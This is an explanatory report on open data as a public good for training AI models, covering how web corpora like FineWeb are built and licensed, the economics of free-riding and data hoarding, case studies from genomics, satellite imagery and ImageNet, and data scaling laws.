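# Open Data as a Public Good for Training AI Models and Sharing Context

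## What is open data for AI, and in what sense is it a public good?

Open data is data that anyone can obtain. A stricter definition also requires that anyone may reuse, change and share it for any purpose. Developers train AI models on open data, and people and AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in several steps using tools) look things up in it. Wikipedia, public-domain books, open scientific papers and archives of web pages are used in both ways.

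Advocates often call open data a public good. In everyday speech, the phrase means something that benefits the public. Economists use it for a narrower property, which some widely used datasets have without being strictly open.

### How a language model learns from text

A language model processes text as tokens, units that average about three quarters of an English word. The *FineWeb Datasheet*, which documents a large web dataset, includes a sample record of a 53-word comment on a recipe for peanut butter and jam crème brûlée. The comment is 69 tokens long.

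Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict each token in a very large body of text from the ones before it. That skill is general because a user can phrase almost any task as a text to continue. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an English sentence followed by the words "translated to French is". In post-training, developers then train the model further on sample answers, people's preferences between answers and graded tasks to shape its behaviour and skills. Pretraining needs by far the most text. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) puts the usual size of a training set between 200 billion and 20 trillion tokens.

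A developer can publish a model while keeping its training data secret. The maker of an open-weight model releases its learned parameters, or weights, so anyone can download and run it. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) separates these models from the much rarer ones whose makers also release the data, the code and the training logs. Llama 3 and Mixtral are open-weight models, and very little is known about how their pretraining data was assembled, according to Penedo and colleagues. OLMo, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), is in the rarer group. Ai2 published Dolma, the full pretraining dataset of the first OLMo models.

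### From web pages to a training corpus

Most pretraining text comes from the web, but raw web pages make poor training material. The AI company Hugging Face documented every step of turning them into FineWeb, a training dataset. It started from 96 snapshots of the web taken by Common Crawl, a non-profit that copies web pages and gives the copies away.

The first step is to extract the main text from each web page's code, which also contains menus, buttons and notices. Common Crawl supplies a plain-text version of each page, but the FineWeb team found that it kept too much menu text, so they ran a separate extraction tool on the original code. *DataComp-LM* (2024), a comparison of ways to build training sets, found that better extraction raised its main benchmark score by at least 2.5 points.

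The team then blocked adult sites by address, kept pages that a language classifier scored at 0.65 or higher for English, and dropped pages with heavy repetition or other signs of low quality. This filtering left about 36 trillion tokens. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023), which describes an earlier corpus of the same kind, reports that filtering removed around half of all documents for not being English and 24% of the rest for poor quality. Hugging Face later returned to the other languages with *FineWeb2* (2025), which starts from the roughly 60% of documents that the English filter had excluded.

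The next step is to remove duplicates. Many pages exist in several copies, on mirror sites and aggregators or in successive crawls of the same address. Comparing every pair of documents in a collection of trillions of words would take too much computation, so the FineWeb team used a faster method called MinHash. It breaks each document into overlapping runs of five words and applies 112 different functions, each of which turns every run into a number. The smallest number from each function goes into the document's signature. The 112 numbers are split into 14 groups of eight, and two documents count as duplicates if all eight numbers match in at least one group. If two documents have similarity *s* (from 0 to 1), any one number matches with probability *s*, so the chance that they count as duplicates is 1 − (1 − *s*⁸)¹⁴. That is 56% for documents that are 70% alike and 92% for documents that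 are 80% alike.

Removing duplicates across all 96 snapshots cut the corpus to 4 trillion tokens, but models trained on the result hardly improved. In one old snapshot that Penedo and colleagues examined, the 10% of the data that remained contained more advertisements and keyword lists than the 90% that had been removed. They therefore removed duplicates only within each snapshot, which left 20 trillion tokens. A last round of filters reduced FineWeb to 15 trillion.

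Finally, developers mix web text with other sources. The FineWeb datasheet warns that code is probably scarce in the dataset and suggests adding code collections and a better-formatted copy of Wikipedia. All this work is expensive, and many companies treat their methods as trade secrets, so an open archive of raw pages is much less useful than an open, finished corpus published with the methods used to make it.

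### Common Crawl and its descendants

Gil Elbaz, who had sold an earlier company to Google, founded Common Crawl in 2007 so that researchers without their own crawler could study the web at scale. Common Crawl says it has about 18 staff, gets most of its money from the Elbaz family's foundation and holds more than 10 petabytes of data, which Amazon hosts under a sponsorship programme. Anyone can download the archive for free. The crawler obeys robots.txt, the file in which a website tells automated visitors what they may fetch, and generally takes a sample of each site's pages.

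Common Crawl's latest crawl ran from 6 to 19 November 2026. According to *November 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Common Crawl, 2026), it contains 2.20 billion pages from 34.2 million registered domains, or 382 tebibytes of uncompressed content. About 768 million of the page addresses, roughly a third, were not in any earlier crawl. When compressed, the plain-text files take up 6 tebibytes, compared with 88 for the full page records. The archive has collected more than 300 billion pages over its lifetime, though many are counted more than once. English is heavily over-represented, at around 43% of the content in 2024.

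Few open resources have mattered as much to language models as Common Crawl. A 2024 Mozilla Foundation study found that at least 64% of 47 language models published between 2019 and 2023 had trained on filtered Common Crawl data. In a submission to the UK government, Common Crawl (2024) estimated that it supplies 70–90% of the training tokens for nearly all large language models. It did not explain how it reached this figure, and outsiders cannot check it because most leading developers disclose little about their data. Mozilla's count is safer to rely on, though it stops at 2023.

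In 2019 Google built a corpus called C4 from a single Common Crawl snapshot and trained its T5 models on it. In 2020 OpenAI reported that filtered Common Crawl data made up most of GPT-3's training tokens, and EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, released The Pile, which combined text from one Common Crawl snapshot with material from other sources. RefinedWeb and RedPajama followed in 2023, then Dolma and FineWeb. According to *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics* (2026), HPLT 3.0, a multilingual corpus from a European project, draws on both Common Crawl and Internet Archive data from 2012 to 2024. The Pile has since gone offline, and its successor, the Common Pile, contains only public-domain and openly licensed text.

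### Degrees of openness

People call all of these corpora "open", but the word means different things for different ones. *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* (Baack, Biderman and colleagues, 2025) sorts datasets into three tiers, each adding a condition to the one below.

- **Replicable.** The makers disclose their sources and processing steps in enough detail for an independent party to build a substantially similar dataset. C4 began this way: Google released the code and instructions for constructing it, without the text itself.
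- **Open access.** Anyone can also download the dataset, but the makers do not claim that every document in it carries a suitable licence. Baack and colleagues place The Pile, Dolma and FineWeb here.
- **Openly licensed.** Anyone may also use, modify and share both the dataset and its components for any purpose. The examples are the Common Pile and Common Corpus, a multilingual collection of about 2 trillion tokens.

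The step from open access to openly licensed causes the most confusion, because many open-access datasets carry an open licence. FineWeb, for example, uses the Open Data Commons Attribution License (ODC-By), which permits commercial use and requires only attribution and the preservation of notices. The licence covers the database, meaning the selection and arrangement of the material, which some legal systems protect separately from the material itself. Its text states that it does not cover the individual contents, which may be subject to other rights, including copyright and privacy. The text gives the example of a database of images, where each photograph keeps whatever licence it had before.

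The crème brûlée comment came from a page on allrecipes.co.uk that Common Crawl copied in October 2021. Hugging Face can license its arrangement of billions of such pages, but it cannot license the comment, because somebody else wrote it. Whether a developer may still train on the comment depends on copyright law, not on the collection's ODC-By license.

Baack and colleagues report that many people make this mistake about Dolma, which carries the same licence. Other publishers are explicit about what they are licensing. HPLT (2023), for example, states in its terms that it owns none of the underlying text and waives rights only in "the actual packaging". Developers cannot easily avoid the problem by sorting the web by licence, because a program can detect that a page links to a Creative Commons licence but not whether the licence applies to the article or to one borrowed photograph.

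Data can also be legally free to use but inaccessible. Google has scanned a large share of the world's digitised books, many of them out of copyright, yet nobody outside the company can get unrestricted bulk access even to the ones Google believes are in the public domain.

### Where datasets fit among economic goods

Economists classify goods by two tests, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* traces to Paul Samuelson and Richard Musgrave in the 1950s. A good is rival if one person's use leaves less for others, which is true of a grain of rice but not of a symphony. A good is excludable if someone can keep others from using it, as a landowner can by fencing a field. A streetlight is not excludable, because whoever pays for it cannot stop the neighbours from seeing by it. A public good is both non-rival and non-excludable.

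| | Rival | Non-rival |
|---|---|---|
| **Excludable** | Private goods: food, clothes, an hour on a rented AI chip | Club goods: a cinema showing, a licensed news archive, a gated medical dataset, a company's user logs |
| **Non-excludable** | Common-pool resources: fish stocks, the capacity of a free public server | Public goods: national defence, Common Crawl |

Every dataset in the table is in the right-hand column because copying a file leaves the original intact. The datasets differ in whether people can be excluded from using them. A publisher sells access to its news archive, and hospitals release a gated medical dataset only to researchers whose applications they approve, often for good privacy reasons. A company's user logs are private in the everyday sense, but they are a club good with a single member, because giving competitors access would leave the records intact even though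 it might well reduce their commercial value.

The infrastructure for accessing a dataset can still be rival. Common Crawl limits how fast people may query its free index server because of frequent abuse, according to its *Frequently asked questions*. Heavy use by one visitor slows the server for others but doesn't affect the archive itself.

Unlike national defence, Common Crawl is non-excludable because its managers choose to keep it open. They could put the archive behind a password, though copies already in circulation would be hard to recall. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that excludability changes with technology and law. It gives the example of radio broadcasts, which anyone with a receiver could pick up until digital transmission made it easy to exclude listeners. Websites that put up paywalls or block crawlers are making their pages excludable, which moves them from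 the bottom row of the table to the top.

The philosopher Angela Kallhoff's definition fits datasets better. She allows a public good to have entrance barriers, provided they do not restrict it to a list of permitted beneficiaries. A lighthouse is useful only to people with boats, but it is still a public good. Common Crawl passes this test, even though only people who can process hundreds of terabytes can make full use of it. The medical dataset fails because someone checks who is requesting access.

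"Digital public good" is also an official label, with different criteria from the economic term. The Digital Public Goods Alliance gives it to open software, data and content that serve the United Nations' development goals. Creative Commons' *Why Digital Public Goods, including AI, Should Depend on Open Data* explained in January 2025 that a dataset now qualifies only if all of it is under an open licence. Logins are acceptable if they do not discriminate between users. FineWeb and Dolma would fail the licensing requirement, although both are about as public as a dataset can be by the economic tests.

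### A commons is a way of governing

Writers on open data also often use "data commons" as a synonym for public good, but the two ideas are distinct. *Knowledge commons* (Madison, Frischmann and Strandburg, 2019) defines a commons as a form of community governance in which a group shares a resource under rules, norms and technical limits. The word refers to the arrangement for sharing the resource, which can be of almost any kind.

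The word "commons" has never had a settled meaning. *Ideas, Artifacts, and Facilities* (Hess and Ostrom, 2003) collected several definitions from legal scholars, including anything that everyone may enjoy without permission and anything that the law bars from private ownership. It traced part of the confusion to Garrett Hardin's 1968 essay on the "tragedy of the commons", which used a pasture open to everyone as its example, as if all jointly owned pastures were open to everyone. Elinor Ostrom won a Nobel prize for showing that communities often manage shared forests, pastures and irrigation systems well. Unlike these resources, knowledge typically isn't depleted by use, as Madison and colleagues point out, so the rules of a knowledge commons deal less with rationing than with who contributes, who maintains the material and who decides what goes in.

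A dataset can be a public good, a commons, both or neither. Mozilla's Common Voice, a collection of recorded speech in more than 120 languages, is both because volunteers create and curate it and anyone may use it for anything. A data trust for singers' recordings, in which the contributors decide together who gets access, is a commons and a club good. Common Crawl is a public good but hardly a commons, since a small foundation chaired by its founder makes the decisions and the people who wrote the pages have no vote. They can block the crawler with robots.txt, and some publishers now dispute what happens to pages it has already copied.

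Hess and Ostrom described the opposite trend, which they and others call enclosure, in which information that used to be free was becoming "privatized, monitored, encrypted, and restricted". They were writing about scholarly journals and databases, two decades before AI companies began signing licensing deals for text.

### Two claims for open data

The case for treating AI data as a public good rests on two claims that need different evidence. The first is that open data makes better models. A fair test of this claim changes only the data and keeps the model and training method fixed. Even a clear gain would leave doubt about whether the data had to be open, because a company can also train on text it has bought or kept private, which might work as well or better.

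The other claim is that open data gives people and AI agents a shared context, a body of facts and lessons that all of them can consult and know the others can consult. Part of the benefit is that everyone has access. If two agents from different companies must agree on the terms of a contract or the status of a bridge, a record that only one of them can open does not help them much. A dataset could satisfy only one of these claims. For example, fifteen trillion tokens of filtered web pages may be very useful for training a model but a poor place to look up a fact.

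## Why would markets supply too little open data, and what happened when data was opened?

Anyone who can download a dataset for free has little reason to help pay for it. Economists call this free-riding, and it is the standard reason to expect markets to produce too few public goods. The size of the loss from this undersupply is hard to establish. The best measurements come from studies of gene sequences and satellite images, where researchers could compare similar cases with and without open data.

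### Free-riding in numbers

Paul Samuelson, one of the economists who defined public goods, set out in 1954 when such a good is worth providing. A buyer of bread compares the price with his own benefit. Everyone uses a public good at once, so the right comparison adds up all the benefits. For a good that either exists or does not, Samuelson's condition becomes

*b*₁ + *b*₂ + … + *b*ₙ > *C*

where *b*ᵢ is the benefit to user *i* and *C* is the cost.

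Suppose cleaning a web corpus costs $10 million and 20 laboratories would each gain $2 million from it. Together they would gain $40 million, four times the cost. But no laboratory would pay for the cleaning alone, because it would spend $10 million to gain $2 million.

The laboratories could split the cost. At $500,000 each, every laboratory would gain a net $1.5 million. But any six of them could cover the cost at about $1.67 million each and still make a small gain, while the other 14 got the corpus for free. Every laboratory would rather be one of the 14, so each has a reason to understate what the corpus is worth to it. A contract that takes effect only when all 20 sign would remove the temptation to let others pay, but any one laboratory could block it by refusing to sign, and someone would have to identify all 20 in advance.

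It is often impossible to get the future beneficiaries of data to help fund it. Nagaraj (2015), in *The Private Impact of Public Maps*, traces two explanations for under-investment in basic knowledge to the economist Richard Nelson: nobody can predict whether the knowledge will prove useful, and much of the benefit goes to other firms and industries. Both apply to Common Crawl, whose founder could not have asked OpenAI for a contribution in 2007 because OpenAI did not exist until 2015.

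A company could instead clean the corpus and sell access. If it charged each of the 20 laboratories just under $2 million, it would take in nearly $40 million, so a market can supply this corpus, though not as open data. But suppose 100 university groups would also gain $50,000 each from the corpus. Giving them copies would cost almost nothing, but they could not afford the laboratories' price, so $5 million of benefit would be lost. If the seller charged everyone $50,000, all 120 customers would buy, but the $6 million in revenue would not cover the cost. Academic discounts help if the seller can tell university groups from laboratories and stop buyers from passing copies on.

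### When one firm would pay alone

Now suppose one large firm would gain $15 million from the corpus, while the other 19 laboratories would still gain $2 million each. The firm pays the $10 million itself and comes out $5 million ahead, but it still has to decide whether to publish the corpus.

Publishing the corpus would bring the other laboratories $38 million. If each of them then took $300,000 of business from the firm, the firm would lose $5.7 million, so it will publish only if doing so earns it more than that in some other way. Otherwise the corpus stays private and more than $32 million of net benefit is lost. The other laboratories could each pay the firm $300,000 to open the corpus, but each would again prefer to let the rest pay.

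Publishing data is most likely to be profitable for a firm that sells something people need more of when data is free. Hugging Face, which published FineWeb, sells computing services to users of its site for sharing models and datasets. Amazon hosts Common Crawl and rents out machines that can process it. Publishing data can also attract recruits and outside researchers who find errors. These motives can fade when a company's strategy changes. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position*, a paper that calls for public AI infrastructure, that a company such as Meta can stop releasing models, or tighten the licence, whenever it likes.

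A firm can also publish the data that matters least to its competitive lead and keep the rest private. P. K. G. Williams (2026) observes in *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons* that AI companies all reuse the same basic training sets derived from public data while spending more and more on their own proprietary data.

### Why firms hoard data that others could use

Jones and Tonetti built the best-known economic model of this problem in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data* (2020). They compare data with factory equipment. If equipment were non-rival, every car worker could use the whole industry's machines at the same time. Data does work this way, so an economy wastes a great deal when each firm learns only from its own data.

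Their simple version has *N* firms that make competing products, such as self-driving cars. Each use of a product generates a piece of data. A firm's output is its labour multiplied by *D*^η, where *D* is the data it can use and η measures how much data matters. That data is

*D* = [α*x* + (1 − α)*x̃N*] *Y*

where *Y* is the output of a typical firm, *x* is the share of its own data that a firm uses, *x̃* is the share of other firms' data that it can use, and α is the weight on its own data. If firms share nothing, *x̃* is zero, *N* drops out, and each firm learns only from its own customers. If they share, every firm's data grows with the size of the whole industry.

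Firms still withhold their data because a rival that has it is more likely to replace them. Jones and Tonetti's 2019 working paper includes a numerical example comparing different owners of the data.

| Who controls the data | Share of a firm's data that other firms can use | Welfare relative to the best outcome |
|---|---|---|
| An ideal planner | 56% | 100% |
| Consumers, who may sell it | 49% | 99.5% |
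| Firms, which may sell it | 13% | 92.5% |
| Nobody may sell it | 0% | 39.6% |

The planner stops at 56% because people in the model dislike having their data spread around. Jones and Tonetti warn that the numbers illustrate how the model works and do not measure any real economy. They set η from a "casual guess" that data accounts for no more than about 5% of GDP, and they assume that a firm that sold all its data would last five years on average. When they varied the threat of replacement and how much people value privacy, consumer ownership usually did better than firm ownership. Firm ownership did slightly better only where the threat was weak and people cared a great deal about privacy.

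Jones and Tonetti favour a market in which consumers own their data and sell it to many firms. In *Consumers should own their data*, a summary for general readers, they suggest that Tesla drivers would pay more for their cars but could earn some of it back by selling their driving data to several companies. The model therefore supports wide use of data, a weaker conclusion than free access for everyone. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Is data nonrivalrous* adds that the results depend on how Jones and Tonetti define data and rivalry. A firm that shares its data does lose the advantage of being the only one to have it.

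A larger gap in the model is that it leaves out the incentive to collect data. In the model, data is a by-product of consumption, so nobody has to be paid to make it. Web text fits that assumption fairly well, since people wrote their recipe comments for other cooks. This also explains why developers get so much text for free. P. K. G. Williams, citing estimates by Kandpal and Raffel, notes that the text would be the largest cost of building a major model if developers had to pay for it.

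Labelled medical images and worked solutions by specialists are different because somebody must pay for each item. A company that had to give such data away as soon as it was finished would commission less of it. More people would use the existing data, but less new data would be produced unless a government, a foundation or a group of users paid for it up front.

### Gene sequences behind a contract

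The race to sequence the human genome shows both sides of this trade-off. The publicly funded Human Genome Project began in 1990 and from 1996 had to post its sequences on an open website within 24 hours. Celera, a private company, sequenced the genome from 1999 until 2001, when it disclosed a draft. It used contracts to restrict the use of data on genes that only it had sequenced. Anyone could view the data and academics could use it for non-commercial research, but nobody could redistribute it, and commercial users had to negotiate a licence. The restrictions on each gene ended when the public project sequenced it, in 2002 or 2003.

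In *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, the economist Heidi Williams (2010) identified 1,682 such genes and followed the research on them until 2009. On average, scientists published 1.2 papers on how each Celera gene relates to traits and diseases, compared with 2.1 for each of the other genes sequenced in 2001. Laboratories offered diagnostic tests based on 3.0% of the Celera genes and 5.4% of the others.

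That comparison exaggerates the effect of the contracts, because the public project had targeted genes of known medical importance first. Williams therefore also compared each gene with itself over time and found that publications about it rose in the first year after it became public. Her cleanest test compares the 1,047 Celera genes that became public in 2002 with the 635 that followed in 2003. The number of earlier papers on a gene does not predict which group it fell into, so the timing looks close to random. The two groups soon had similar numbers of new papers each year, but accumulated knowledge about the later group stayed behind until the end of the data, by about as much as one lost year of research would explain. Williams estimates the overall reduction in research and products at 20 to 30%.

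The effect is large for such mild restrictions. Drug companies reportedly paid $5–15 million a year for the data, but a university laboratory paid only $7,500–15,000. One scientist told Williams she was unsure whether she could share the data with her own graduate students. Such uncertainty may have put off people Celera never meant to exclude.

Some researchers may have moved to other genes, in which case science as a whole lost less than 20 to 30%. Celera's arrival may also have sped up the sequencing of the entire genome, since the public project moved its target from 2005 to 2003 after the company announced its plans. The estimate takes Celera's entry as given, so it doesn't show whether the world would have been better off without the company. Williams suggests that a government might have served the public better by buying out Celera's rights for a lump sum and releasing the genes at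 once, which would have kept the incentive to sequence them.

### Satellite images and gold

NASA's Landsat programme began photographing the Earth's surface for a public purpose in 1972. Its designers had farming in mind, but the images also show geological features that can guide a search for gold. Mining companies had long made their own maps, so the public images might have added nothing.

Landsat needed 9,493 image blocks to cover the Earth, and equipment failures and clouds delayed some of them for years. Nagaraj used these accidental delays to study major gold discoveries between 1950 and 1990. He compared the change in discoveries in blocks that had just received usable images with the change over the same years in blocks that had not. This method controls for fixed differences in how much gold the blocks contain and for worldwide swings in the gold market. As a check, he used cloudiness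 to predict when a block would get its images.

Discoveries almost doubled once Landsat had mapped a block. Small exploration companies' discoveries rose by a factor of 5.8 and large companies' by a factor of 1.7, so the small companies' share rose from about one discovery in ten to one in four. *The Private Impact of Public Data*, the version published in 2022, reports the same pattern. Nagaraj roughly estimates that each mapped block yielded an extra $17 million over 15 years.

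Landsat's effect on gold discoveries was almost three times as strong where mining companies had secure property rights and clear regulation. Where institutions were poor, Landsat helped large companies but not small ones. Gold deposits are rival, so a company that finds one early may only have beaten another to it. The value of the extra discoveries therefore overstates the gain to society.

Landsat's images were public in these years but not free. *Current and near-term advances in Earth observation for ecological applications* reports that use grew exponentially after the programme adopted a "free and open" policy in 2008. The European Space Agency later adopted the same policy for its Copernicus satellites. Faster computers would also have increased use, so the growth alone is weak evidence of the policy's effect. *Improving data access democratizes and diversifies science* (2020) uses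 about 24,000 Landsat publications, matched to almost 3,000 places, to examine the effect of lower prices and looser sharing restrictions. It reports a substantial increase in the quantity and quality of research.

### Surveillance video and Chinese AI firms

Unlike the gene and gold cases, the one studied in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2022) involved training an AI system, though the data was never open. Chinese police agencies hire facial-recognition companies to analyse street video, and the contract gives the companies access to the video. Shops as well as police can then use software trained on it.

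Any government contract can help a company by bringing it money, reputation or connections, so Beraja and colleagues isolated the effect of data by studying only companies that had won a police contract. They measured how each company's output changed after its first contract, then compared companies hired in areas with many surveillance cameras per person to those hired in areas with few. Over three years, the companies hired in areas with more cameras released about 1.9 more commercial products than the others, an increase of 20.2% on their earlier level. They also released 2.9 more products for government. The two groups had followed similar trends before the contracts, and the result held when the researchers adjusted for contract size and local wealth.

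The measurements are indirect. Beraja and colleagues inferred the amount of data from the number of cameras, and used a program that sorted the software by type of customer with about 72% accuracy. The number of products is also a weak measure of their quality. The finding that more data helps an AI company gives governments a reason to release data, but it equally gives companies a reason to keep what they have. Beraja and colleagues warn that giving data to selected firms could discourage new entrants, and that the surveillance behind it can infringe civil liberties. Publishing the video would remove the selected firms' advantage, but it would also expose everyone the cameras recorded.

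### How a common dataset coordinates a field

A dataset can also be valuable because everyone in a field uses the same one. If one group reports 85% accuracy on its own photographs and another reports 80% on different ones, nobody can tell whether the first group has a better method or easier photographs.

ImageNet let researchers compare image-recognition programs on the same data. Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues released it in 2009 as a collection of web photographs labelled by online workers. From 2010, an annual contest gave every team the same 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories and scored their programs on test images whose labels the organisers kept secret. A program made an error if none of its five guesses matched an image's label. The best error rate was 28% in 2010 and 26% in 2011. In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto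 reduced it to 16% using only the contest's images, about ten points ahead of the next team. Easier data could not explain the gap, so their neural network, AlexNet, persuaded most of the field to change methods within a few years. By 2015, the winning error rate was below 4%.

A field that shares one test dataset can tune its methods to that dataset's quirks. In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a new ImageNet test set by following the original procedure, and models scored 11 to 14 points lower on it. But the models' ranking barely changed, so ImageNet had still been a good guide to which methods were better.

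ImageNet's makers do not own the photographs and let researchers download them only for non-commercial use, so the dataset was never open in the strict sense. Researchers could still compare methods on it because every serious research group could get the same files.

The Protein Data Bank, an archive of the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, opened in 1971 with seven structures. Working out a structure in the laboratory is slow and expensive, so free-riding might have left the archive with too few structures. Journals and funders prevented this by making deposit a condition of publication, which gave each scientist a private reason to contribute. The archive now holds more than 200,000 structures, free for anyone to use.

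A contest called CASP has tested methods for predicting these shapes every two years since 1994. Teams predict each structure from the protein's chemical sequence alone, and the organisers use structures that laboratories have solved but not yet published, so nobody can look up the answers. On a scale from 0 to 100, the best teams' typical score for the hardest proteins stayed at around 40 for the decade to 2016. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold scored just under 60 in 2018, and its successor scored 87 in 2020 after training on about 170,000 structures from the archive. The contest made the advance obvious to biologists who had heard many earlier claims of success.

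Neither case has a comparison group. Neural networks were improving speech recognition before AlexNet, and they might have succeeded at image recognition a little later without ImageNet. The protein archive is more likely to have been necessary, because no single company could have collected half a century of laboratory results from around the world.

### Does open data mostly help the largest firms?

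AlexNet trained on two consumer graphics cards in under a week. AlphaFold's successor needed the equivalent of 100 to 200 graphics cards for a few weeks, and large language models now train on thousands of chips for weeks or months. As computing costs rise, fewer people can turn a free dataset into a good model.

Tan and colleagues base their case for public infrastructure on this trend. They compare AI with a library whose books are free but so numerous that readers must hire a private guide to find anything. Even downloading and storing a large dataset is difficult on ordinary equipment. They also argue that volunteers who build datasets and tests may think they are creating shared infrastructure when they are supplying companies that publish little in return. Those companies can combine the shared data with records of how people use their products, which nobody else has. Data and computing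 power are economic complements, so when one becomes free, the owners of the other gain.

With Landsat, by contrast, small companies gained most from public images. A small exploration company could act on an image with equipment it already had or could hire, whereas a laboratory with a free corpus still has to pay for training. But even with language models, the largest firms gain less from openness than their heavy use of open data suggests. In the earlier example, the big firm values the corpus at $15 million but would have built it anyway for $10 million, so it saves only $10 million if somebody else publishes the corpus first. The 19 smaller laboratories together gain $38 million, because they would otherwise have had no corpus.

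Open data can therefore narrow the gap in data while the gap in computing power remains. Groups without large budgets have done well when they had both. The non-profit LAION trained image models on openly available data and public supercomputers in Europe, and Tan and colleagues report that such community models matched or beat comparable closed ones at the time of release. They add that European language-model projects later split public computing time among so many separate efforts that none had enough to train a frontier model. Keeping the data closed would not have given those projects more computing power, so the remaining gap is a better argument for sharing computing power, or for making heavy users give something back.

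### From genes and gold to language models

Celera's restrictions mattered because, for up to two years, nobody else had sequenced the genes. Most web text, however, has substitutes. A wealthy company without access to FineWeb could clean Common Crawl's archive itself or run its own crawler, so an open corpus mainly saves it money and time. A university group could not do this, and without an open corpus it might be unable to study pretraining at all. Text that only one organisation holds in usable form, such as Google's scans of out-of-copyright books, is a closer parallel to Celera's data.

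We cannot use the 20 to 30% fall in papers and diagnostic tests, or the doubling of gold discoveries, to estimate how much open data would change a language model's benchmark scores. Geologists and biologists used the data directly, whereas a training corpus affects a model only through a long and costly process. The Celera result applies best to research on language models. Scientists who study how training text shapes a model's behaviour need to see the text, much as biologists needed the gene sequences, and restrictions on access probably discourage them in similar ways.

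Researchers have also been slower to coordinate around common datasets for pretraining than for images. Developers trained on different and often secret corpora, so an outsider could not tell whether a better score came from the data, the model's design or its size. DataComp-LM followed ImageNet in giving every team the same data, in this case a pool of web text. Tests for language models need more protection than ImageNet's did, because published questions and answers end up on web pages that later models train on. Keeping the answers unpublished, as CASP does, is safer.

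The incentive to collect data matters more for language models now than when developers relied almost entirely on the web. People have already written the web's text, so a developer who publishes a cleaned copy gives up at most the advantage of having cleaned it. Companies now also commission new material from specialists, and part of what they pay for is exclusivity. A rule that forced them to publish this material immediately would probably lead them to commission less of it.

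## How much do models improve with more and better open data?

Training a language model on more text improves it, but each doubling helps less than the one before. Choosing better text can help as much as a large increase in computing power, and open corpora have improved a great deal since 2019. Text is scarcest in languages that people rarely write online.

### What one doubling of the data does

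Developers track pretraining with the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) gives the example of a model that has read "I really like" and must predict "chocolate". The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right token, averaged over many tokens. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 25% would have a loss of 1.39, which would fall to 0.69 at 50%.

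Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, measured how the loss depends on the size of the model and the amount of data. They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted a formula to the results:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

Here *L* is the loss, *N* is the number of parameters (the values a model adjusts as it learns) and *D* is the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can be sure what a writer will say next. *A*/*N*^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size. *B*/*D*^β, the data term, is the extra loss from training for a limited time on a limited sample of text. *A*, *B*, *E*, α and β are fitted constants.

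Doubling *D* multiplies the data term by 2^−β, however much data there was to begin with. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated β at 0.2849, so a doubling cuts the data term by 18%. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) refitted the formula to 240 of the results, which they read off a published chart, and got 0.3658, a cut of 22%. The two fits differ mainly because the original team's fitting program stopped too early, as one of that team's lead authors later confirmed.

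The table applies both fits to Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters that Hoffmann and colleagues trained on 1.4 trillion tokens.

| | Original fit (2022) | Re-estimate (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Data exponent β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 |
| Data term at 1.4 trillion tokens | 0.142 | 0.075 |
| Data term at 2.8 trillion tokens | 0.117 | 0.058 |
| Fall in the data term | 18% | 22% |
| Fall in the total loss | 1.3% | 0.9% |

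Doubling the data cuts the data term by a larger percentage in the re-estimate than in the original fit, but the term itself is smaller, so the total loss falls by about 1% in both. Halving the data term would take 11 times as much data according to the original fit and almost seven times as much according to the re-estimate. Training a model of the same size on twice as many tokens also takes twice as much computation.

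Several doublings of training data together make a visible difference. A 2020 scaling law by Jared Kaplan and colleagues had encouraged developers to spend extra computing power mostly on larger models, and many of the largest models of the time, including DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter Gopher, were trained on only about 300 billion tokens. DeepMind then used the same computing power to train Chinchilla, a model a quarter of Gopher's size, on more than four times as much text. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects, over seven points more than Gopher.

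The formula can mislead when researchers fit it to the wrong mix of experiments. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) fitted it to two sets of models trained on Wikipedia. The constant *A* was 4.26 million for the set in which model size and data grew in step, and 239 for the set in which they varied separately. If the two always grow together, the fit cannot separate their effects on the loss. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a different formula, which in one test predicted the loss of models outside the fitted range of sizes with about a third of the error.

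The constants also depend on the text. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) includes several estimates from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The ideal number of tokens grew as compute raised to the exponent 0.55 with an early version of DeepSeek's dataset, and 0.476 with a later one. Besiroglu and colleagues cite DeepSeek's explanation that better data makes it worthwhile to train a larger model on fewer tokens per parameter. A corpus's token count is therefore a poor guide to its value unless its quality is also known.

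### Training on the same text again

A developer who runs out of new text can reuse the old text. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) tested this with about 400 training runs in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*. A model with 8.7 billion parameters that was trained on the same 44 billion tokens four times finished with a loss only 0.5% higher than one trained on 178 billion unique tokens once.

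To account for repeats, they replaced *D* in the scaling law with an effective amount of data:

*D*′ = *U* + *U* *k* (1 − e^(−*R*/*k*))

*U* is the number of unique tokens, *R* is the number of repeats after the first pass, and *k*, about 15.4, sets how quickly repeats lose their value. Four passes over a corpus are equivalent to one pass over 3.7 times as much unique text, ten passes to 7.8 times, and forty to 15 times. The limit is 16.4 times, however many passes are made. Muennighoff and colleagues also found that a developer short of natural-language text could fill up to half of the training mix with code without hurting performance on language tasks.

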